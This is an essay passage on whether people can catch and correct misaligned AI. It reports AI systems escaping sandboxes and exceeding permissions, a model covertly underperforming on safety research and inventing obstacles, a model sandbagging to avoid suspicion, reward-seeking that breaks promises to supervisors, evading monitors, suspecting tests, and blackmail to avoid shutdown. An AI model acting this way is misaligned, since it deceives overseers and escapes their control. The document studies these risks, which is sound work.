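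Shah also expected AI systems to fail in less serious ways before any failure caused extinction. He presumed that people would learn from those failures and not "just hack around it and fix it and redeploy it". In Bergal's account, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected the opposite on both points. They thought human-level AI would probably arrive fast, perhaps with a jump, and that companies would have an incentive to patch faulty systems and redeploy them. Bergal considered this a large part of the disagreement. She suggested looking at cases where technology companies had corrected their software, especially when doing so went against their short-term profit.

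Bergal was struck that much of the optimism did not rest on technical knowledge, even though most of the interviewees were technical researchers. Whether companies stop and repair a broken product is arguably a question for economists or sociologists. Shah and Christiano both said evidence about how institutions handle such problems could change their views. Christiano described a common attitude in machine learning, which is to try many things, expect some problems and assume people will probably solve them. He thought the most important question dividing optimists and pessimists is probably whether this attitude is right.

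Gleave was optimistic with reservations. He thought that companies would have to solve some safety problems just to make useful products, and that far more people would work on safety once the danger was nearer. But he thought that AI researchers had become almost obsessed with flashy results and were neglecting reliability. Even in aeronautical engineering, where safety standards are very high, early versions of a system have accidents. He did not expect AI researchers to give safety as much attention as aeronautical engineers do until strong commercial or outside pressure forced them to.

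### The jet engine comparison

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also compares AI to aviation, but finds the comparison more reassuring. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he responds to the fear that somebody will get a superintelligent system slightly wrong, turn it on and immediately lose control. He compares this to building the first transatlantic jet and sending it across the ocean untested with a thousand people on board, which nobody would do. Airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning, and LeCun expects the same of AI. He adds that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, while designing a reliable one takes expertise. On this view, the fact that AI disasters are easy to imagine is not evidence that engineers can't prevent them.

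TIME's editors added a note that trial and error in aviation killed thousands of passengers. This doesn't refute LeCun, since aviation did become safe, but his method depends on people still being there to find the cause of a failure and change the design, as they were after each crash. Trial and error can therefore deal with AI failures of that size, even terrible ones, but not with a successful takeover, because nobody would be in a position to apply the lesson.

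Engineers can also assume that an engine will behave much the same on a test stand as in flight under the same conditions, since a cracked turbine blade won't hold together just because it is being inspected. Developers can't assume this of a deceptively aligned AI, which may behave well during tests and differently once deployed.

LeCun is also confident because he thinks engineers can build AI with fixed objectives that it must obey, and he sees no link between being intelligent and wanting to dominate. Both are prevention objections. Someone who accepts only the comparison with jets has a much weaker case than he does.

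### Checkpoints on the way to disaster

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs the "checkpoints for intervention" argument from what critics have said and written for the public. Before a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, let the economy become fully automated, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. They could decide otherwise at each point. In the shortest version, the psychologist Steven Pinker says that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice such a threat and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was worried about existential risk, though mainly from people misusing AI.

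Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would at first depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so it would want to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. This objection is about AI having too little power, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing problems. It would hold only until machines could build and run this infrastructure without people. Even until then, wanting to keep people alive and working is compatible with taking control away from them.

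The paper separates the checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after, and finds the later ones unpromising. A superintelligence would plan and persuade far better than people, so it could probably earn or steal what they refused to give it, break into military networks, and store backup copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off.

That reply holds for a full superintelligence, but if progress is gradual, people would deal with many weaker systems first. An AI might be better than any human at finding software flaws and still be poor at running a secret operation for months. The later checkpoints could stop such a system. It is unclear whether people would use these chances to prepare for stronger systems or would only stop the system in front of them.

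The paper considers the earlier checkpoint, deciding not to build the dangerous system, more promising. People would have to recognise what they are about to build and then cooperate in not building it, and either step could fail. New models have shown abilities that nobody predicted, and researchers who look inside a model can arrive at a plausible but mistaken account of how it works. On cooperation, the paper cites the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. No leading lab paused, although the economic benefits at stake were still limited.

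The letter also exposes a gap in the argument. The argument concludes that humans will be able to prevent disaster, but that protects nobody unless they act, and the labs refused to pause even though they could have. Still, their refusal is only modest evidence about the future, because in 2023 nobody could point to a serious incident that a pause would have addressed. A lab might respond quite differently after such an incident.

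### Why warnings may not be enough

A warning shot is an early, containable case of misaligned behaviour that shows people there is a problem. Carlsmith expects some warning shots if misalignment is a real danger. A weak system is easier to stop than a strong one, and it is more likely to misbehave when it will get caught, because it is worse at predicting when that will happen. Researchers may also provoke such behaviour on purpose, in settings they are confident they can control. If early AI agents lie to people, break out of closed environments or take resources without permission, everyone should be very worried, but it is better for this to happen early.

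The most worrying kind of warning shot would come from a system that behaves well in training while planning to seek power later. Such a system needs some understanding of itself, of people, and of the difference between training and real use. Ordinary mistakes don't require that understanding, so the false statements made by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, were not warning shots of this kind.

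Carlsmith thinks it would be overoptimistic to rely on warning shots, even if AI improves slowly, and he gives three reasons.

People may recognise a problem and still not solve it. The problem may be hard, or the fix may only teach the AI to hide it. If developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn not to lie, or it may learn to avoid only the lies that get detected, which the penalties can help it identify. Suppose an AI tells 100 lies and its reviewers catch 70. After training, they catch none. The AI may have stopped lying, or it may still be telling the other 30. The reviewers would count zero lies in both cases, so they need another way to check, and they must keep that check out of the training.

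A more capable AI may also give fewer warnings, whether or not anyone has fixed its goals, because it better understands what people want to see and which attempts to gain power they would detect. People could then conclude that they had solved the earlier problems, or that those problems arose because older systems were less intelligent. In a footnote, Carlsmith suggests that the period of open misbehaviour could be short, because the understanding that lets an AI see the benefits of power may be much the same as the understanding that lets it see the downside of getting caught. If an AI acquires both at almost the same time, it might spend hardly any time making clumsy attempts to gain power, even while AI ability in general rises gradually.

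Of Carlsmith's points, this one does the most damage to Garfinkel's argument, because it implies that even if progress is gradual, the evidence of problems may not be. It isn't decisive, though, because Carlsmith also notes that people may become better at detecting bad behaviour, so the outcome depends on which side improves faster.

His remaining reason is that some people will go ahead despite knowing about the problem. Some will think the risk is smaller than others do, and some will accept it for profit, power or a short-term benefit to society. To show how strong the temptation could be, Carlsmith imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, which live in a laboratory and do intellectual work in return for food and entertainment. They can design vaccines, win elections and make a billion dollars for whoever employs them, but they would also seize power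 if it got them more food. Carlsmith thinks many people would find it hard to leave them in the laboratory during a pandemic, and that politicians and companies who refused their help would lose to those who accepted it.

Carlsmith's real-world example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. National and international leaders began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. The problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since harm from AI could be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to its source. If a company's AI steals money, the victim can be identified within days, whereas nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Incentives to correct AI should therefore be stronger than incentives to cut emissions, at least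 for harm that people can see.

Competition does not always undermine safety. Carlsmith points out that drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market first, yet this has not produced a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have kept standards up. But the gains from being first may be larger with AI, and as more organisations become able to build powerful systems, safety depends increasingly on the least careful of them.

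### Recalls, laws and bans

Carlsmith also argues that people might respond to AI failures by changing the conditions for later systems, as well as containing each incident. If AI systems already in use began to steal money, manipulate people on a large scale or take control of infrastructure, companies could recall products, legislators could pass new laws, governments could sign agreements, and customers could demand something safer. A frightening enough failure might even lead to worldwide bans on some automated systems, though such bans would seem out of the question in calmer times.

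His precedents are technologies that people have used less than one would have predicted from a simple look at the incentives. Well-known accidents contributed to large reductions in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. Nuclear weapons have spread less than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950. People have also refrained from cloning humans and from some kinds of human genetic engineering, mainly for ethical reasons rather than because they lacked the technology.

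The precedent of nuclear power shows that accidents can turn a society against a valuable technology. But Carlsmith thinks the reaction was plausibly harmful on balance, so the precedent isn't evidence that alarm leads to good decisions. Human cloning shows that people can hold back without waiting for a disaster, but few companies or governments gave up much by forgoing it. A ban on capable AI would require them to give up far more. The US order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 was quick and effective, but it concerned misuse and lasted less than three weeks.

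Carlsmith describes several ways this kind of correction could fail. AI could improve so quickly that laws and safety standards lag behind, especially once AI does much of the work of improving AI. Safe systems might be more expensive or less capable than risky ones, a disadvantage that some call an "alignment tax". Without strong coordination, careful developers would then fall behind careless ones, as would anyone using well-behaved AI to defend against badly behaved AI. A deceptively aligned system could also wait for years after release and act only when circumstances changed, for example after other AI systems had thrown society into disorder.

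People might also see a problem but decide that correcting it would require giving up too much. They could then end up sharing power with AI systems that had gained it without permission. Carlsmith expects this arrangement to be dire and doubts it would be stable, since the systems would still have reasons to want more power.

He says correction might well be enough to avert catastrophe, but this isn't guaranteed. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. So a person can accept all his doubts about warning shots and still think humanity will probably survive.

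### The first system that could succeed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more pessimistic. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that even lessons people have learned well may fail when they matter most. People can make mistakes and learn from them only before any AI is able to take over, but their safety methods have to work after that point, when a failure would leave no chance to try again. They compare this to, among other things, space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch.

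The idea that humanity has one chance is older than the book. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* attributes it to several earlier writers and lists it as one way superintelligent AI, if dangerous at all, differs from most technologies. Carlsmith makes the related point that catching deception in simple systems doesn't show that a method will work at every level of ability, just as someone who can catch a child's lies may not catch those of a much cleverer adult.

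The argument is strongest when it concerns incentives. A deceptively aligned AI has a reason to behave well only while it is too weak to take over. Suppose developers have built ten generations of AI, each more capable than the last, and all ten have behaved well. If the eleventh is the first that could take over, the developers have only seen how AIs behave when they can't.

In a 2025 review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that the argument relies on a large, sudden leap between the AI systems people have experience with and the first one that could take over. If progress is more gradual, people can learn from systems that are almost as capable as the dangerous one and use them to help with safety research.

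This is a good reply to the idea that the eleventh generation will be entirely unfamiliar. If it is only 5% more capable than the tenth, most of what developers know about the tenth should still apply. But a small gain in ability can cause a large change in behaviour if it takes an AI from certain defeat to likely victory. A prisoner filing through a bar is hardly stronger on the day it gives way than on the day before, but only then can he escape. So gradual progress doesn't fully answer the point about incentives.

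An AI's chance of overpowering humanity might rise gradually, for example from 1% to 5% to 30% over several generations. If an AI expected its developers to replace it next month with a successor that had different goals, it could have reason to gamble on a 5% chance. A failed attempt would give people a very clear warning. But an AI that expected its successors to share its goals could wait for better odds, and people would not get that warning.

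Researchers can also try to obtain the missing observation by deceiving the AI, giving it what looks like a real opportunity to escape or take control but is in fact a harmless test. If the system can't tell the difference, its behaviour is evidence about what it would do with a real opportunity, but good behaviour is much weaker evidence if the system suspects a test. The dispute therefore depends partly on how often AI systems suspect they are being tested, which developers were reporting on by 2026.

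### Failures and repairs in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models. According to Fortune (2026), they had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate software. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were involved. It then contributed to Hugging Face's report on the incident and promised to publish more after an internal review. Security researchers, executives and much of the AI industry pressed it to share what it had learned.

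LeCun does not see the incident as a sign of deeper danger. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that he told Fortune the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, the sandboxes had holes and were horribly designed, and such incidents are entirely preventable. He may well be right about the sandboxes, but OpenAI's later tests showed that the models' behaviour was also part of the problem.

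After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, did so 0% of the time. Such a large difference between two models on the same test shows that bad sandboxes were not the whole problem.

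This is close to what Garfinkel and Shah predicted. An AI failed in a way that fell far short of catastrophe, people noticed, and within about two months the same company had a new test and a model that passed it. The company kept building more capable systems in the meantime. The 0% figure does not prove that the model never fails. Even after 100 clean trials, for example, a true failure rate of 3% would still be fairly plausible, and at that rate an agent that people use millions of times a day would fail very often.

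Astra was also harder to assess. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use other AI systems to monitor it for signs of trouble. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra relies less on written reasoning than its predecessor, yet mentions much more often that it may be in a test. Astra may therefore suspect a test more often than its written reasoning shows. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this limited what it could establish from its own tests. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" that people are becoming less able to monitor models' reasoning. He said this monitoring currently has no good substitute.

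According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But OpenAI also found that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers had instructed them to try. It saw no evidence of models hiding reasoning inside apparently unrelated text. So Astra can sometimes avoid detection, but these findings don't show that it chooses to do so for reasons of its own.

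Anthropic's record also shows a large improvement. Its testers put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5, which the US government had withdrawn in June, did this in 39% of scenarios. In November, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the new model's rate was 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

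Suspicion could in principle account for the whole improvement. If a model suspected a test in nine scenarios out of ten and behaved perfectly in those, but behaved just as Mythos 5 did in the tenth, its overall rate would be a tenth of 39%, or 3.9%, without any change in how it acts when it thinks nobody is testing it. However, Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, scored 3.3% on the same measure although it voiced suspicion less often. If suspicion explained most of the improvement, Opus should have done clearly worse. This is not proof, because a model may have suspicions that it doesn't voice, but it makes a real repair more likely than the figures for Mythos would alone.

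The repair was not perfectly smooth. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1, which came between these two versions, exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and published it for transparency. Its monitoring found no deliberate underperformance and no long-term strategic deception. But under pressure the model was less honest than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false, so one kind of behaviour can evidently improve while another gets worse.

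Outside testing of this sort makes correction more likely than a company's own tests do, because outsiders may look for faults that the developers did not think of. It helps most when the company publishes the findings, as Anthropic did here.

In the most troubling case of the year, GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. OpenAI described the problem on November 4 in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that were working and invent obstacles. OpenAI then compared the model's performance on matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when testers presented the work as research on making AI safer, compared with about 16% when they presented it as research on making AI more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

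The underperformance coincided with ethical doubts the model had about the work. Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, could trouble anyone, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The model had no evident plan to gain power. The case is still serious because the model gave the impression of trying while it held back, and correction depends on people being able to catch such behaviour.

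People caught the fault within about two months of the model's release, long before it could have caused a disaster, so Garfinkel's argument passes that part of the test. But OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed it, and the company relied on staff who knew the work well enough to notice that something was wrong. Noticing such faults may become harder as AI takes on research that fewer people can follow. The same model had scored 0% on the test that followed the Hugging Face incident, so repairing one known fault had not prevented a new one.

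In this case, fixing the problem has also taken longer than detecting it. OpenAI established that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for good results, but did not find the exact cause. Developers can still train against the behaviour without knowing the cause, but they then face Carlsmith's problem with penalising lies. If a later model does equally good work on both kinds of research, it may have stopped holding back, or it may be holding back only where nobody has thought to compare.

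## White-box control: whether developers can shape an AI's motives directly

OpenAI can train GPT-6 Astra to stop holding back on safety research without first finding out why the model holds back, because training requires only a score for each piece of work. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think this kind of access gives developers far more control over an AI than anyone has over another person. They argued this in "AI is easy to control", a November 2023 essay on their website AI Optimists, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes much of their argument to dispute it.

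Pope and Belrose compare training an AI with bringing up a child. Parents set an example, reward and punish, but they cannot reach the connections in the child's brain that produce the behaviour. What a child learns from a scolding depends on the child's brain, and some do the opposite just to rebel. Most people still grow up reasonably kind. Developers have white-box access to an AI, meaning they can read and change all of its internal numbers, so Pope and Belrose expect them to do much better than parents.

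Steven Byrnes, who studies the drives that make people sociable, thinks children turn out kind mainly because evolution gave them drives such as compassion. In his view, crediting upbringing for this is almost like crediting it for their four-chambered hearts. If he is right, the success of ordinary upbringing does not show that even crude training works. The claim that developers have a much more precise tool is separate and depends on how that tool works.

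### How gradient descent changes a model

A language model is a calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a computer runs the model on an example and scores the result. Using a method called gradient descent, it then calculates how a slight change to each weight would have affected the score, and moves each weight a little in the direction that would have improved it. It then repeats the process with the next example.

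Take a model with a single weight, w, which answers any question by multiplying the input by w. The input is 2, the right answer is 10, and w starts at 3. The model answers 6, so its squared error is (6 − 10)² = 16. The slope, which is how fast the error changes as w rises, is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. A negative slope means that raising w reduces the error. The rule is

new w = old w − step size × slope.

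With a step size of 0.05, w rises to 3.8 and the answer to 7.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. A second step raises w to 4.28 and the answer to 8.56. This procedure improves w without anyone having to guess a better value or know what w stands for.

Trial and error could also find the right value of one weight. With billions of weights, almost every random change is useless, and the final result alone doesn't show which weight caused an error. Pope thinks evolution is closer to trial and error, which is one reason he rejects predictions about AI based on evolution.

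Pope and Belrose apply this to deceptive alignment. Suppose an AI is secretly planning to kill its developers. Gradient descent will tend to repurpose the parts of the network that work on the plot, because they could be improving the score instead. If this is right, training can remove a hidden goal that no test of behaviour would reveal.

The argument gives a real reason to doubt that a scheme would survive training if it doesn't improve the AI's performance, but a weaker reason if it does. An AI might perform well because it expects good performance to preserve its plan. Weakening the plan would then worsen its score, at least until another motive produced the same performance, so gradient descent could leave the plan in place.

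### Access without understanding

The term "white box" suggests something people can see through, which has led to a common misreading. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responded in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that there is a huge gap between having an AI's weights and understanding what is going on inside it. He said he had skimmed the essay. Pope replied that the point was about optimising with full access to a system's internals, and had almost nothing to do with interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers mean. He said that optimising with this access controls a system better than optimising from outside, even if the person doing it "has no idea how the system functions internally".

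Byrnes became so tired of this confusion that he asked everyone to stop using the term. He proposed two statements that both sides should accept. The first is that it might take decades of work to explain why a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt and not "banana", whereas the designers of an airplane that pitches left in low air pressure could probably find out why fairly quickly. The second is that developers can view every weight in the model and run gradient descent on all of them, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. Byrnes thinks neither fact alone is enough to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

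Understanding would help with some of the essay's claims. Pope and Belrose say that developers control everything an AI sees, can intervene in its thinking while it runs, and can reset its memory between experiments so that it never adapts to them. These powers are useful for testing a model, but the main argument does not depend on them.

That main argument is a prevention objection, even for the murder plot, because gradient descent would remove the plot during training without anyone learning that it existed. White-box access supports a correction objection only when developers have found a fault in a model and retrain it to fix the fault.

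Neither version gives any reason to think that AI will lack power. Pope told Soares that human values are easy for an AI to learn and act on, and that developers will therefore get an aligned system before they get one that can destroy civilisation by itself. The argument offers no protection if the dangerous system comes first.

### Understanding that comes too late

Soares's main complaint was about the order in which he expects discoveries to come. He expects researchers to eventually understand what happens inside AI systems well enough to align them. But he expects that they will first see where designs waste effort and learn to make the systems much more capable, and that somebody will build the more capable version before the alignment work is finished.

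Pope's correction partly answers this complaint, since gradient descent can change a model that nobody understands. The complaint still applies to any plan to check an AI's motives by reading its internals, and to the theory behind the training. Soares pointed out that Newton's mechanics passed every test for a long time and then failed at very high energies. A first theory of how AI motives form might likewise fail when AI systems become far more intelligent and have real opportunities to act against people.

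He compared being confident in present training to breeding squirrels that reproduce well and concluding that they would never invent birth control. Squirrels can't invent it, so their record of reproducing is no evidence of what they would do if they could. Humans were able to invent birth control, and they did. Pope answered that evolution and machine learning work so differently that we can't draw conclusions about one from the other. That is a fair objection to the analogy, but we still haven't observed how a trained AI behaves once it has options it never had in training.

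Soares also thought the essay confused knowing with caring. He wrote that an advanced AI will obviously be able to work out what humans want, and that the hard part is making it care. Pope said that he and Belrose had meant caring, because they were arguing about which concepts an AI will base its decisions on. One commenter noted that GPT-4 carries out the tasks it understands as well as describing them, and asked why this shouldn't count as some evidence of caring. If a stranger helps you when you are in need, you take it as some evidence that the stranger cares about you, even though a schemer might have done the same.

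It is some evidence, but how much depends on whether the behaviour continues in new situations. In a comment on an earlier essay, Belrose writes that internalising a goal is something like continuing to pursue it in new situations, so the question is how far training generalises. Researchers can test that, which makes it a much better question than whether an AI "really" has a goal.

### Competition and other kinds of AI

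Byrnes thinks an easy technical solution to control would leave the larger problem unsolved, because people might not use it. He considers a catastrophic takeover likely even if such a solution exists.

Byrnes expects some people to deliberately build an AI that strongly wants something they want themselves, such as a better solar cell, victory in war or a lot of money. He thinks others will come to see it as unethical to create only obedient machines without aspirations. Some will trust a guardrail that does not work, a few would welcome AI as humanity's successor, and occasionally somebody will build such an AI just to see what happens. The future would then contain both well-supervised AI systems and uncontrolled ones that seek power. Which of them prevails would depend on regulation, whether attack is easier than defence, and much else. Byrnes is very uncertain about this, but he does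 not think careful consideration can lead to a figure as low as 1%.

This is the most damaging criticism of the 1% estimate, and it applies even if the technical argument is correct. A method of prevention protects people only from the AI systems whose builders use it. If 99 out of 100 developers train their systems well, everyone's safety still depends on how powerful the hundredth system becomes and whether people and the other 99 systems can stop it. To get from "AI is easy to control" to "extinction is very unlikely", Pope and Belrose also need to argue that uncontrolled systems would have too little power to overpower humanity or would be corrected in time.

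Byrnes's other main criticism is that the essay treats facts about current language models as facts about all future AI. He expects the most powerful systems to work more like brains and to keep changing their own weights as they think, so an experiment on such a system might be out of date as soon as the system had read something new. He adds that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it, so the argument about the murder plot evidently fails for brains. He guesses that this is because brains edit desires with a much cruder method than gradient descent.

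Belrose replied in the comments that the argument requires only that developers align the system with some white-box method, whether or not it resembles a language model. She added that experiments could include a period of continued learning, and that if this learning made the system unstable, its abilities would suffer along with its alignment. She also asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite all secret desires.

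By 2026 the most powerful systems were still language models, as Pope and Belrose had expected, but their training had changed. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that most of a model's inclinations came from learning to predict human text, followed by a little training on human feedback. Companies have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and a grader, usually automated, scores the attempt. Gradient descent still adjusts every weight, but now toward what the grader rewards, which may differ from what the developer intends.

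### Happy humans or a pressed button

Sam Marks, another AI researcher, had asked about this gap in a comment on Byrnes's essay. He agreed with Pope and Belrose that white-box access is a real advantage, that evolution is in many ways a misleading comparison, and that gradient descent probably makes it harder for an AI to sustain thinking that does not help its performance.

But suppose people train a model by pressing a thumbs-up button exactly when an answer makes them happy, and the model knows about the button. Marks asked whether the model will come to value happy humans or button presses, and thought the answer was not obvious. The two goals seem about equally simple for a model that knows enough about the world. Human behavior doesn't settle the question either, since many people get addicted to things that act directly on the brain's reward circuits.

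More of the same training would not determine whether a model's goal is to tell the truth or to please the user. Both goals lead to the same answers, so they get the same score on every example, and the score does not lead a model to one goal over the other. The scores differ only when the goals call for different answers, for example when a false answer would please the user more than the truth. If the person rating the answers is fooled too, training will favour the wrong goal.

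Marks feared this could appear suddenly as models improve. A model cannot value the button before it knows the button exists, and it gains nothing from trying to trick its overseers until it is good at deceiving them. Earlier, weaker models would then be falsely reassuring.

Marks guessed that his deepest disagreement with Pope and Belrose was about what happens over many generations of AI. They expect each controllable generation to help control the next, indefinitely. Another commenter pointed out that this works if each generation is properly aligned, but not if developers can only stop each one from doing serious damage. In that case, every AI smarter than humans might have its own goals and turn on people once its tasks became too hard to check. Marks agreed, and thought a risk below 1% would require a concrete plan for passing alignment from one generation to the next.

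### Measuring what the model is aiming at

To test Marks's question, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believes about its grader and checked whether the model's behaviour changed too. Watching a model behave well would not show which goal it has, because a model with either goal behaves well. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

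To change those beliefs, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents described what graders reward but never showed an AI acting on this information, so the model could not simply copy the behaviour. Putting the information in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have disbelieved it or recognised it as a test.

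Their first attempts failed. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favours a certain style of code. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that copies its grader's taste may do so only because it assumes users share that taste.

The final design therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style f and that users prefer the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs written in style f, the measure is

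R(grader prefers f, users oppose it) − R(grader opposes f, users prefer it).

A model that always follows the grader scores 1, a model that always follows users scores −1, and a model that ignores both scores 0. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that they could still detect changes in styles that were already very common or very rare. They used style choices that don't affect code quality, such as single or double quotation marks. As a check, they trained three versions of an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three.

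They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and a fictional European law. When two of the others conflicted, the results changed comparatively little or not at all. So the later versions had not simply become more obedient to whatever documents they had read.

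In the most striking test, which involved honesty, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
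|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader wanted the task finished about doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. The late version often wrote out this choice in its reasoning.

These figures partly support Pope and Belrose. Training had a powerful effect, and the late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. But it stayed honest only while it believed honesty would be rewarded. On these tasks, training produced a model that largely did what it thought would score well (in Marks's terms, it attended to the button), although nobody at OpenAI had set out to give it that aim.

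The result has limits. Højmark and colleagues tested mostly coding tasks, where they expected the effect to be strongest, and the trend varied from test to test. The versions of o3 they tested were not the one OpenAI released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking, and that the amount or type of training may matter.

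Released models, however, show related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report that the independent evaluator METR, using one of its test set-ups, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. They also cite Anthropic's documentation of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

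### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training a model in many different settings can help if training in just one would teach it the wrong goal. This approach works for many faults, but it may not work for reward-seeking.

The essay *Physics of RL* explains why with a simple mathematical model. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 10,000 training attempts. If it trains the AI on ten kinds of task, each kind gets 1,000 attempts, which may be enough for the AI to learn a separate good habit for each. With 1,000 kinds of task, each gets only ten attempts, so a habit that helps with one kind gets very little reinforcement, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards can gain from all 10,000. In the essay's model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough.

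In December, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research made such reasoning more formal. Their framework, presented in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), measures which pressures in training make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

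Wanting to do what the user intends is a general strategy, as reward-seeking is, so varied training should favour both. They score differently only where the grader is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 kinds of task have a grader that rewards cheating, a model that follows the user's intentions does well on 950 of them, and a competent reward-seeker does well on all 1,000. Repairing those 50 graders would remove the reward-seeker's advantage but would not give the intended motive one, because the two would then score the same on every task.

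After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic tested how bad graders affect a model. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (Alexander, 2026) describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks. Otherwise it was no worse than the ordinary version, and refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do such things if the researchers told it that it was being graded and made a grader clearly visible.

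This result partly supports Pope and Belrose. Bad training did not corrupt the whole model, unlike in a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, where an AI trained to write insecure code began to praise Hitler. But the model set aside its ethics when it believed that a grader wanted something else, and a developer who tested it only on ordinary requests would have missed this.

### Choosing a motive and repairing one

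Developers can influence which motive a model acquires. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* (2026) describes an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They started with two identical models and trained one on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained them by affordability. They then trained both models on those same cheese preferences. The first model took more pro-American positions on policy, while the second came to prefer accessible products in art and fashion.

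This bears on Marks's question because the same rewarded behaviour led to different values depending on the reasons developers supplied. Behaviour alone therefore does not determine what a model learns to care about. In the experiment's main safety test, where an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down, the method reduced the rate of harmful actions such as blackmail from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. The researchers have not tested whether the effect lasts through heavy reinforcement learning, the kind of training during which o3's reward-seeking grew.

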